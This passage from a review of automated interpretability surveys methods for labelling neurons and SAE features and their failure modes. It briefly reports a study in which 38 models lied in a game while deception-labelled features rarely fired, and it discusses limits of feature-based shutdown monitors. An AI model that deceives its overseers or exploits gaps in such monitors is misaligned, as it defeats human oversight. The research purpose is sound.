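The neuron's predicted activation on an image is the sum of each concept's weight multiplied by the probability that the image contains that concept. An image with a 0.9 probability of showing skis and zero probability of showing the other concepts gets 2.60 × 0.9 = 2.34. If the list also contained dogs with a weight of 0.8 (an invented figure), a clear picture of a dog would get about 0.7. A reader could then see from the label that the neuron responds to both skis and dogs, but more strongly to skis, a difference that an unweighted list would not show.

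The weights come from the neuron's whole range of activation. A model that matches images with text estimates how likely each concept is to appear in each image. A regression then fits weights to predict the true activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A final search adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough. On new images, the predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The stricter ablation score puts the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones. The average there was only 0.07, which is over three times the best earlier result but means the labels still fail to reproduce most of what the neurons do.

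For language models, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the examples before labelling them. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Compute the unit's average activation on each 512-token excerpt of a web corpus, and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters on that basis.
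3. Show the explainer the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write one label per cluster.

One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compared the unit's activation on those texts with its activation on 1,000 unrelated ones. The score is the probability that a text written to fit the label activates the unit more than an unrelated text does, so chance is 0.5. Each row of the table averages the scores of about 60 units. The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from OpenAI's 2023 release, and those in the other rows come from a method that also uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

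| Units | Best of five PRISM labels | Average of the five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The main reported gain, from 0.64 to 0.85, compares OpenAI's single label with the best of PRISM's five. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels belonging to other neurons as a control, the best of five still scored 0.65, as high as OpenAI's single labels. The rise from 0.65 to 0.85 is good evidence that at least one of a neuron's five PRISM labels is usually true of it. It doesn't show that all five are, and their average score is no better than that of a single ordinary label.

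There was no clear gain on SAE features. This may be partly because these features are already more specific than neurons. The scoring may also disadvantage them, because the printed formula gives no credit for ties, and a feature that fires rarely will often have zero activation on both texts.

PRISM always produces five clusters, whether or not the unit has five meanings. It also groups excerpts by their overall topic, so a unit that fires on a single word could get five labels for five kinds of document containing that word. Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the five labels are in meaning and treat high similarity as a sign that the unit has only one meaning. A checker can also read the labels and merge those that mean the same thing.

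*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about the neuron rather than the examples. GPT-4o reads the most strongly activating excerpts and drafts several long labels, then splits them into short statements, each giving one condition under which the neuron fires. A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar meanings, and the most central statement in each group becomes a provisional label. GPT-4o then rewrites each label in up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round, and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

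Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B received about five labels each, and those in two other models received between two and three. The rewriting step raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. This comparison of NeuronScope with and without its last step supports rewriting labels in response to scores, but it does not test whether several labels are better than one. Liu and colleagues address that question only with side-by-side examples of their labels and those from an earlier method.

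Those examples are mixed. For a Llama neuron that the earlier method linked to the names of certain US cities, NeuronScope gives three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These labels describe the same idea and differ only in breadth. For another neuron, the first draft includes words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final labels relates to calculation. One of the six concerns plus signs in version-control systems such as Git, which don't appear in any of the printed drafts. Splitting, grouping and rewriting can evidently lose or add a meaning without anyone noticing.

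NeuronScope also drafts its labels from the highest activations, and PRISM in its usual form looks only at the top 1% of excerpts. Both methods can separate two meanings that each produce strong activations, but they would probably miss a meaning that appears only at moderate strength, like the dogs in neuron 136.

Kopf and colleagues also tested PRISM on weaker activations. The best-of-five score stayed at 0.85 when they used the top quarter of excerpts instead of the top 1%. The middle two quarters scored 0.74 each and the bottom quarter 0.69, close to the 0.65 to 0.68 they got from random controls. These quarters cover all text, including text on which the neuron is hardly active, so we would expect low scores at the bottom. The result for the top quarter suggests that a labeller can sample much more widely than the top 1% without lowering the score.

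### Whether weak activations matter

There is a reasonable case for ignoring weak activations, because they may be noise and may have little effect on what the model does. Anthropic made both arguments about SAE features.

Its clearest measurement of noise is for an Arabic script feature in a small one-layer model. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in that model's training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises to 98% for activations above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. A label of "Arabic script" is therefore wrong for about three-quarters of the weakest activations. But 25% is almost 200 times the background rate, so even these activations carry some information about Arabic.

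Anthropic took four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the label. The strongest activations all matched well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. Anthropic listed several possible causes. A weak activation might represent low confidence or a related idea. The SAE might have separated its features imperfectly, or overlapping features might interfere with one another. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weaker activations. The remedy depends on the cause, and you can't tell the cause from the ratings alone.

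The argument about effect is that when a feature's activation doubles, it adds twice as much to the model's internal state. In a one-layer model, this effect carries through almost directly to the output. Anthropic conceded that it had no conclusive argument for larger models. It also observed that setting weak activations to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

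Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect directly, though for neurons in an image model. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the model's accuracy and its loss (a measure of prediction error) changed on each image. A neuron's impact I on an image is the average of the two changes, each taken as a fraction of the total over all images. They then calculated how much of the neuron's total impact came from the images that activated it most:

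top impact(β) = Σ |I| over the top fraction β of images / Σ |I| over all images

| Images included, strongest first | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (about 15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (about 100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 39% |
| 50% | 77% | 85% |

An image in the top 0.03% has, on average, almost nine times the impact of a typical image, so each strong activation does matter more. But there are so few of these images that they account for a quarter of one percent of the total impact, and a label based on 15 images leaves the rest unexplained. The measure may overstate the importance of weak activations, however, because it sums absolute values. Small random changes that help on one image and hurt on the next add up instead of canceling out.

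La Rosa and colleagues found something similar when they masked one range of activations at a time and counted how often the image model changed its answer. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of answers, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They concluded that the model uses activations of all strengths. The effect was also concentrated at the top, since masking only the strongest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of answers, nearly as many as masking the entire highest range.

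There is less published evidence for SAE features in language models. One reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that removing small activations harms a model's next-word predictions less than removing large ones, but still does harm. It gives no figures. The reply also suggests that a better summary than a simple count of activations is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on texts that fit the label.

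For the imaginary unit, snow accounts for 300 × 9 = 2,700 out of a total of 2,700 + 9,700 × 4 = 41,500. That is 6.5% of the activation, compared with 3% of the firings, so "snow" is a bad label on either measure. If the 9,700 other contexts had activations near 0.1, snow would still make up 3% of the firings but would account for 74% of the activation. Someone could then fairly argue that the feature is about snow and the rest is background. The weighted share is reliable only to the extent that effect grows in proportion to activation, but it takes seconds to compute and distinguishes these two cases.

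### When a label can leave out the weak range

Leaving out weak activations is easiest to defend when the label will be used only for strong ones. For example, researchers sometimes force a feature to several times its normal maximum to see how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature's faint responses to other monuments hardly matter for predicting a result like that.

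Labelling a unit from its strong activations alone is also defensible when someone has tested the weak ones and found that they do little. The test sets every activation of the unit below some cut-off to zero, runs the model on ordinary text, and measures how much its predictions change. If they barely change, the label can describe just the activations above the cut-off, provided it gives the cut-off. The test has to use the kind of text that the label's readers care about, since a weak activation that makes no difference on web pages might matter in code. It also covers only one unit at a time, and weak activations that are negligible in each unit could still have an effect together.

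Using a feature as a monitor requires more care. The LessWrong post discusses shutting a model down when a "code error" feature fires too much. Such a monitor would raise false alarms because the feature also fires on many things that are not code errors. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses some real errors. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know what the feature responds to above and below it, and the top examples show only the strongest activations.

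Weak activations matter most to someone tracing how the parts of a model work together. The reply on LessWrong gives the example of a later feature that adds the Golden Gate Bridge feature to one for positive sentiment. We could explain the later feature when the bridge feature is strongly active. When both inputs are weak, we would need to know what a weak activation of the bridge feature means, and we can't learn that from a label written from the top examples.

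For neurons, the default should be to check the whole activation range, because most neurons are polysemantic and the image-model results show that much of their effect can come from outside the top activations. For SAE features, the evidence so far suggests that the weak range probably contains a looser version of the same subject, but this evidence comes from a few mostly hand-picked cases. Reading ten excerpts from each of eight bins takes perhaps half an hour, which is too long to do for a million features but worthwhile for one that somebody intends to rely on.

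## Telling a word pattern from a concept

A label can fit a feature's activations at every strength and still be wrong about what triggers them. Suppose every excerpt that activates a feature contains the word "wait", and in each one the writer also drops a plan and tries something else. The explainer could write "the word 'wait'" or "changing course after a mistake", and either label would fit every excerpt.

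The first label, which names a word, is wrong if the feature fires on changes of plan whatever the wording. The second, which names a concept, is wrong if the feature fires on "wait" wherever the word appears. Someone using the second label to find changes of plan would then get false alarms from "wait for the bus" and miss every change of plan that didn't use the word.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives an example of a word pattern labeled as a concept. One feature fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its original label was about algorithmic processes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) may contain another example. It put 38 models in a game that rewarded lying about which faction they belonged to. All of them lied, but in the models examined with SAEs, features with automatic labels about deception seldom fired during the lies. Those features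 may respond to words about deception, which a liar has little reason to use, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Why the excerpts can't settle it

Text can contain the word, the concept, both or neither. Two of the examples below come from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| | Change of plan | No change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "wait" | "Wait, this is the wrong road" | "Please wait by the entrance" |
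| Doesn't contain "wait" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | Most other text |

If a feature's top examples all contain both the word and the concept, they can't show which one activates the feature. A routine detection score may not help, because random non-activating text usually contains neither, so a scorer could sort the excerpts correctly with either label. Finding out which one activates the feature requires text that contains the word or the concept but not both.

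Short excerpts make a word label more likely. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which labels features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, gives GPT-4o each active token with only five tokens on either side. The prompt also includes an instruction to "focus on the special words". If a feature fires on "wait" only after a failed attempt two sentences earlier, the excerpt will include the word but not the failure.

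Highlighting has a similar effect. It shows the token where a feature fired, but the model's state at that token also contains information about the text before it. A feature for changes of plan has to fire on some token, and "wait" is a likely one, so highlighting can make it look like a feature for that word.

The prompt also partly determines whether the explainer describes a word pattern or a concept. Wang and colleagues steer it towards concepts by showing it whole 128-token passages, asking for a shared topic, style or intent, and telling it not to look for a trigger token. With those instructions, it would probably describe a "wait" feature by whatever theme the passages happened to share.

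A single-word label is more plausible for a feature in the first layer than for one later in the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looked for features that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants, and found that 91% of those in GPT-2 small were in the first layer.

### Insert, paraphrase, compare

The first test is to insert the suspected words into unrelated text. The checker finds the tokens that activate the unit most strongly, adds a few of them to passages on other subjects, and records the unit's highest activation before and after. Inserting random words into a second copy of each passage helps check whether any disruption of the text has the same effect.

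The second test is to paraphrase activating text without those words or their close variants. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should confirm that each paraphrase still contains the concept. A model can often recognise a concept without its usual vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) used 96 clinical vignettes that conveyed emotions without naming them, and the internal states of six models separated emotional from neutral text perfectly. Those tests didn't examine single features, which can still depend on keywords.

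The checker then compares both sets of activations with the unit's activations on ordinary text and on the original excerpts.

| Inserted words activate it | Word-free paraphrases activate it | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The word or phrase |
| No | Yes | The concept |
| Yes | Yes | Both, or a broader concept that includes the word |
| No | No | The word in a particular context, or neither suspect |

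The feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" belongs in the last row, because neither inserting "stop" alone nor paraphrasing with "cease" activates it.

A feature can also fail a test on one wording because the SAE has a separate feature for that wording. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. A test of the first feature with "state" would fail even though the SAE represents the word. An expert noticed this split only by reading the two features side by side.

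### Inserting words into text without reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied these tests to features that look as if they represent reasoning. They took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

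d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The team took the 100 highest-ranked features as candidates in each of 22 configurations, except one that produced only 78. The 14 main configurations covered three models, several layers and two reasoning datasets. Six more covered three other models, and two used a different ranking measure.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning text. They inserted these into Pile passages in eight ways. Some methods put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or swapped them for existing words. Others inserted two- or three-token phrases, or a token with the words that usually come before it. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using d, and classified the feature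 by its largest effect. The shares below are averages and ranges over the 14 main configurations.

| Effect of insertion | Threshold | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | d ≥ 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 26% | 10–55% |

In the first three rows taken together, a few inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, which is the paper's main result. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. Taking the best of eight attempts makes a positive result more likely, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2.

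More seriously, a d of 0.2 is a very small change. If activations followed a bell curve, 58% of altered passages would exceed the unaltered average, compared with 50% if insertion did nothing. The share of candidates with a large effect, 23% to 66%, is a better estimate of how many a few words can strongly activate. This share also depends on the model, and in the two Gemma 2 models it was at most 8%.

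Mean activations can make the effect look stronger than it is for most features. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 found on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The means were probably so close mainly because a minority of features had very large activations.

A feature can fire on a wide range of tokens and still be easy to trigger by inserting three of them, so checking whether its activation is concentrated on a few tokens doesn't replace the insertion test. Ma and colleagues measured concentration as the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. The average share was lowest, at 0.40, in a configuration where inserted tokens affected 90% of the candidates.

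### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Inserted tokens had a negligible effect on the remaining candidate features, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples, testing up to 20 features per configuration. Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning passages with their activations, and proposed a pattern that might explain them. In each round it wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on the reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

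To qualify as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to meet three criteria:

1. It activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It doesn't activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It remains stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary or style but keeps the logic.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the others.

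The published counterexamples from Gemma 3 4B include a feature that fired on "First, I need to", whether the writer was analysing a search query or coring an apple. Another fired on formal words for organising things, such as "break down" and "categorize". It responded to a corporate safety manual but not to a paraphrase in which the writer planned to "split the big task into smaller bits". A label such as "breaking a problem into parts" would have looked right on this feature's strongest examples.

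The standard is strict because Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases per feature, so a feature that missed only one in ten would still produce at least three misses about 89% of the time. Most searches ended much sooner, however. Of the 153 features in the paper's summary of search lengths, 115 needed at most two rounds, so at least three in ten of the texts of each kind succeeded. This is good evidence that these features depend heavily on wording, though a capable model looking for weaknesses will find more failures than would occur in ordinary text.

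Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One supposedly non-reasoning text plans an answer about sourdough, starting with the biology of fermentation, which could reasonably count as reasoning. Another paraphrase reduced a passage planning how to discuss the ethics of AI to a single statement about biased training data. It kept a conclusion but lost the planning, so a planning feature should not have fired on it.

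A feature that fails as a reasoning feature may still have a meaning broader than one word. Gemini described one such feature as responding to abstract nouns for tasks and texts, such as "process", "question" and "paragraph". That is a category of meaning, though much narrower than reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether strengthening a feature improved reasoning. They took the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and added each one's direction to the model's internal state at twice that feature's maximum activation. They then measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

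| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, but steering two of the three features sharply reduced accuracy on GPQA. Both scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all, which makes the results weak evidence about what the features represent. The paper also warns that steering is an unreliable guide, because making a model write "wait" more often can change its answers even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning.

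### Why sparsity can favour word cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the cue and not the reasoning. They model the internal state on reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is a single direction for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other part, b·g, is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread randomly and evenly over many other directions. Training penalises activation, so the best solution shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets any activation smaller than that amount to zero.

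Suppose both parts have size 1, the fixed amount is 0.1, and the varying part spreads over 400 directions. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its energy (the sum of squared activations). The varying part has a typical size of only 0.05 in each direction, so about 95% of its activations become zero and it keeps about 1% of its energy. By the theorem, the energy kept from this part falls exponentially with the number of directions for a given penalty. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

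The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore plausibly explains the experimental results, but it can't show that real models store reasoning this way. The paper presents the theorem as motivation for the experiments.

### What carries over to written labels

Ma and colleagues picked the features in this study by contrasting two corpora, and no explainer labelled them. Contrasting corpora tends to select features for words that one corpus uses more, and written-out reasoning is full of stock phrases. An explainer that saw "First, I need to" in every excerpt might have labelled the phrase. The 45% to 90% is therefore not an estimate of how many automatic labels describe a word pattern as a concept. The tests still apply to automatic labels, because in both cases someone sees a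 feature fire on texts that share a subject and concludes that it represents the subject.

A feature that fires on "wait" could also fire on changes of plan that don't use the word, so activation by a word doesn't show that a feature responds only to that word. Testing paraphrases could reveal this, but Ma and colleagues used them only on features that inserted tokens had barely affected. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning information spread over many features.

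*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests labels more directly, using Gemma 3 27B features with labels from Neuronpedia. Karne chose features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, then tested whether each feature also fired on the same content in other forms.

| Layer | Missed English paraphrase | Missed Serbian version |
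|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 30.1% |

Most of these features, unlike the reasoning features, passed a test of ordinary English rewording. But Karne had selected them because they responded in two languages, and the paraphrases didn't have to avoid specific words, so names and key terms could remain. Karne also points out that when one feature doesn't fire, a more general one may fire in its place.

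Even these features partly depend on how the text is written. Serbian can be written in the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet with no change of meaning. At layer 53 the features missed 25.6% of the Latin versions and 34.6% of the Cyrillic ones. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

The two alphabets also provide some of the best evidence that features can respond to more than particular tokens. The model's tokens for one alphabet don't overlap with its tokens for the other, so features tied to specific tokens couldn't produce the overlap found in *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026). The paper compared the features active at the end of 30 sentences in each script, across five Gemma 3 models. The number of shared features divided by the number active in either version averaged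 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

### How often a surface rule is enough

Wang and colleagues estimated how many features in a whole dictionary represent concepts. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B and drew 1,000 features at random from each. A language model read ten strongly activating contexts per feature, each from a different document. A feature passed if at least six contexts shared a meaning or function and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and local grammar.

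Only 17.2% of features passed in a standard SAE, which processes one token at a time. The rest include both features that a surface rule describes and features with no clear pattern, so a surface rule suffices for at most 82.8% of features. The census also looked only at strong activations. Still, for a randomly chosen feature of this SAE, ten excerpts that seem to be about the same thing are not enough to support a concept label.

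The share was 34.8% in a "Mean-Chunk" SAE, which averages the model's state over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding it. Averaging reduces the influence of any single word and increases that of a subject that runs through the passage, but it also hides which token the feature fired on.

Wang and colleagues then ran both kinds of test on five reasoning patterns, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice). For each SAE, they selected the feature that best detected each pattern and fixed its threshold. They then tested the feature on passages with the reasoning but without the usual cue words, and on passages with the cue words but without the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

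This comparison puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the test passages removed or kept the words their features had fired on. The scoring method also affects the results. When the team scored the standard SAE's features over the same 128-token chunks and reset their thresholds, its backtracking feature's false-positive rate on the word-only passages fell by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points.

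The combined results are also more modest than the 66% figure. The combined score averages, over all five patterns, how often a feature detected the reasoning without cue words and how often it correctly rejected the words alone. The standard SAE scored 46.6%, and three versions of another chunk-level design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never fired would score 50%, since it would miss all the reasoning and reject all the misleading words. Processing longer passages helped, but even the best-matching feature for each pattern was far from a reliable detector of reasoning.

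## Recognising labels that fall back on familiar concepts

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so critics suspect that an explainer will describe any feature using concepts people already use. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that a language model may pass its biases and limitations into the labels it writes. The study doesn't measure this effect, and its labelling method also relies on familiar concepts, because it averages the names of objects.

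The suspicion that labels fall back on familiar concepts combines three claims. Labels may be too vague to test, many different units may receive the same label, and the explainer may name a well-known theme when the unit follows an odd or unnamed rule. There is evidence that all three happen, but much less evidence that a preference for familiar concepts causes them.

### Vague labels

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists the automatic labels of 25 randomly chosen features from Gemma 2 2B. Sixteen of them contain "references to" or "related to", as in "terms related to bonuses and rewards". That wording leaves open whether the feature fires on the word "bonus", on any passage about pay, or on something narrower. Most of the 25 labels name a definite subject, such as roofing materials or air conditioning, and Grindrod describes the features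 as highly specific. Only a few, such as "numbers and their relationships", are vague about the subject.

Some of the vagueness comes from the instructions given to the explainer. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5 mini label 36,864 features from 16 top contexts each, and asked for a short description that was "concise but not too vague". A label of a few words can't include exceptions, even if the explainer noticed them.

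A reader can check whether a label is too vague by trying to name a text on the same subject that should not activate the feature. If the label gives no way to choose one, no single text can prove the label wrong.

### One label on many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often labels repeat in a public collection of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The collection has only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of features share their label with another feature. "Plural nouns" appears on 101 features. The repetition is concentrated in a few labels. The ten most common cover 38.9% of the features, while 129 labels occur only once.

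The shared labels omit differences that the labeller had noticed. According to their notes, some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. Of the 70 features in the collection that have notes, 39 have a note containing a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

McCann also measures how far a label identifies its feature. With N features, of which n_a have label a, the information a label supplies on average is

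I = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) · log₂ n_a

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose two of four features are labelled "plural nouns" and the other two are labelled "he" and "she". Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits. "He" and "she" each identify one feature, but "plural nouns" leaves two possibilities, and choosing between them takes 1 more bit. Half the features have that label, so the labels fall short by 0.5 bits on average and supply 1.5.

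Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them on average, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone leaves 101 candidates.

These figures don't measure how often labels repeat across a whole SAE. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or gendered words, so the collection contains unusually many related features. The count also includes repeats in different models and layers, although a reader normally knows which model and layer a feature comes from. Of the 106 repeated labels, 60 span more than one layer. However, counting only exact matches understates the problem, because it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels. The total number of features is also unexplained. The paper lists 470 Gemma features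 and 277 Pythia features, which makes 746 after removing the one duplicate it mentions, not 722.

People wrote all of these labels. McCann expects language models to reuse labels at least as much, because they see fewer activations and write in a narrower style, but the paper doesn't test this.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. More than 150 labels mention coffee, but exact repeats are rare. Three features have the label "references to coffee", and two others share "references to coffee and its cultural significance". McCann's measure would therefore show little reuse among these labels, even though many differ only in phrasing.

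Small differences in phrasing between labels do not reliably show how the features differ. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fit it especially well, then measured all five features on every list. The intended feature responded most strongly on only two of the five lists, by a clear margin for "references to cafés and coffee culture" and a narrow one for "mentions of coffee and related terms". The test used only words and short phrases, so it may have missed differences that appear in longer passages.

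### Scoring whether a label picks out its feature

Ordinary detection can't reveal this problem, because it tests one feature at a time. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes a "discrimination score" that compares each feature with its closest neighbours:

1. Find the features that overlap most with the one being tested, for example the top eight. Overlap is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
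2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts, for example four. One text in each pair activates only the feature being tested, and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. Give a scorer the label and have it rate how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the text that activates the feature gets the higher rating.

If one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and a neighbouring feature fires on them in biology, the label "plural nouns" fits both texts in each pair. The scorer can then only pick at random, so the score should be about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1.

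McCann estimates that the score, with eight neighbours and four pairs each, takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. That is a lot for a whole dictionary but reasonable for a feature that someone plans to use. The paper doesn't test its score on any labels, and the formula needs a small correction because it gives no credit for ties. A scorer that rates both texts equally would produce 0 instead of 0.5.

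McCann's alternative divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. It needs no extra calls to a model, but it would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101 however accurate the label is. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to make each label unique.

### Familiar names for odd patterns

Ronge and colleagues also looked for features whose labels name the wrong thing. They found several by testing features on short texts of their own:

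| Label | What the feature fires on |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The fragment "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
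| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Almost 97% of all tokens |

They also strongly suppressed the "coff" feature to see how Llama's output changed. Llama normally continued a sentence about a funeral with "coffin", but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket" instead. This supports the view that the feature represents the fragment "coff" rather than the drink coffee.

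These labels are wrong or incomplete, but the cause isn't always clear. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in most text, so the explainer may have been given only excerpts about coffee. In that case "coffee" was a reasonable label, and the error came from how the examples were selected. The label about hazards is more likely to be the explainer's error. It combines two senses of "exposure" that share little except the word, which suggests that the explainer was given examples of both and described their themes instead of naming the word.

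Grindrod gives a similar example from the one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023. The automatic label for one feature is about physical actions that involve force or effort. The feature's strongest examples include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", and Grindrod suggests that it fires on verbs that take a body part. Fluttering eyelids involve little effort, so the mistake could be found from the top examples, without better sampling. This is one person's reading of one feature, but it fits the claim that labels fall back on familiar concepts better than the coffee case does.

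The climate change label is the easiest to spot. Far less than 97% of text is about climate change, so a feature that fires on 97% of tokens must respond to something else, at least when its activation is weak. It takes seconds to compare how often a feature fires with how common its supposed theme is, and a large mismatch in either direction means the label needs more work.

Ronge and colleagues chose their cases to show that such failures exist, so we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are. Their paper also describes labels that held up, including "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" and one about phrases such as "would have".

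### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct label for a real feature in advance, so OpenAI's 2023 team made "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activation that each follow a chosen rule. Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label 19 of these puzzles. The labels' average similarity in meaning to the true rules was between 0.84 and 0.87, depending on the model and the prompt.

The scale is hard to interpret, so that figure may be less impressive than it sounds. On the same measure, GPT-3.5's labels for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons had a similarity of 0.82 to OpenAI's labels, and most of OpenAI's labels predicted the neurons poorly. An average similarity also doesn't show which details the explainers missed.

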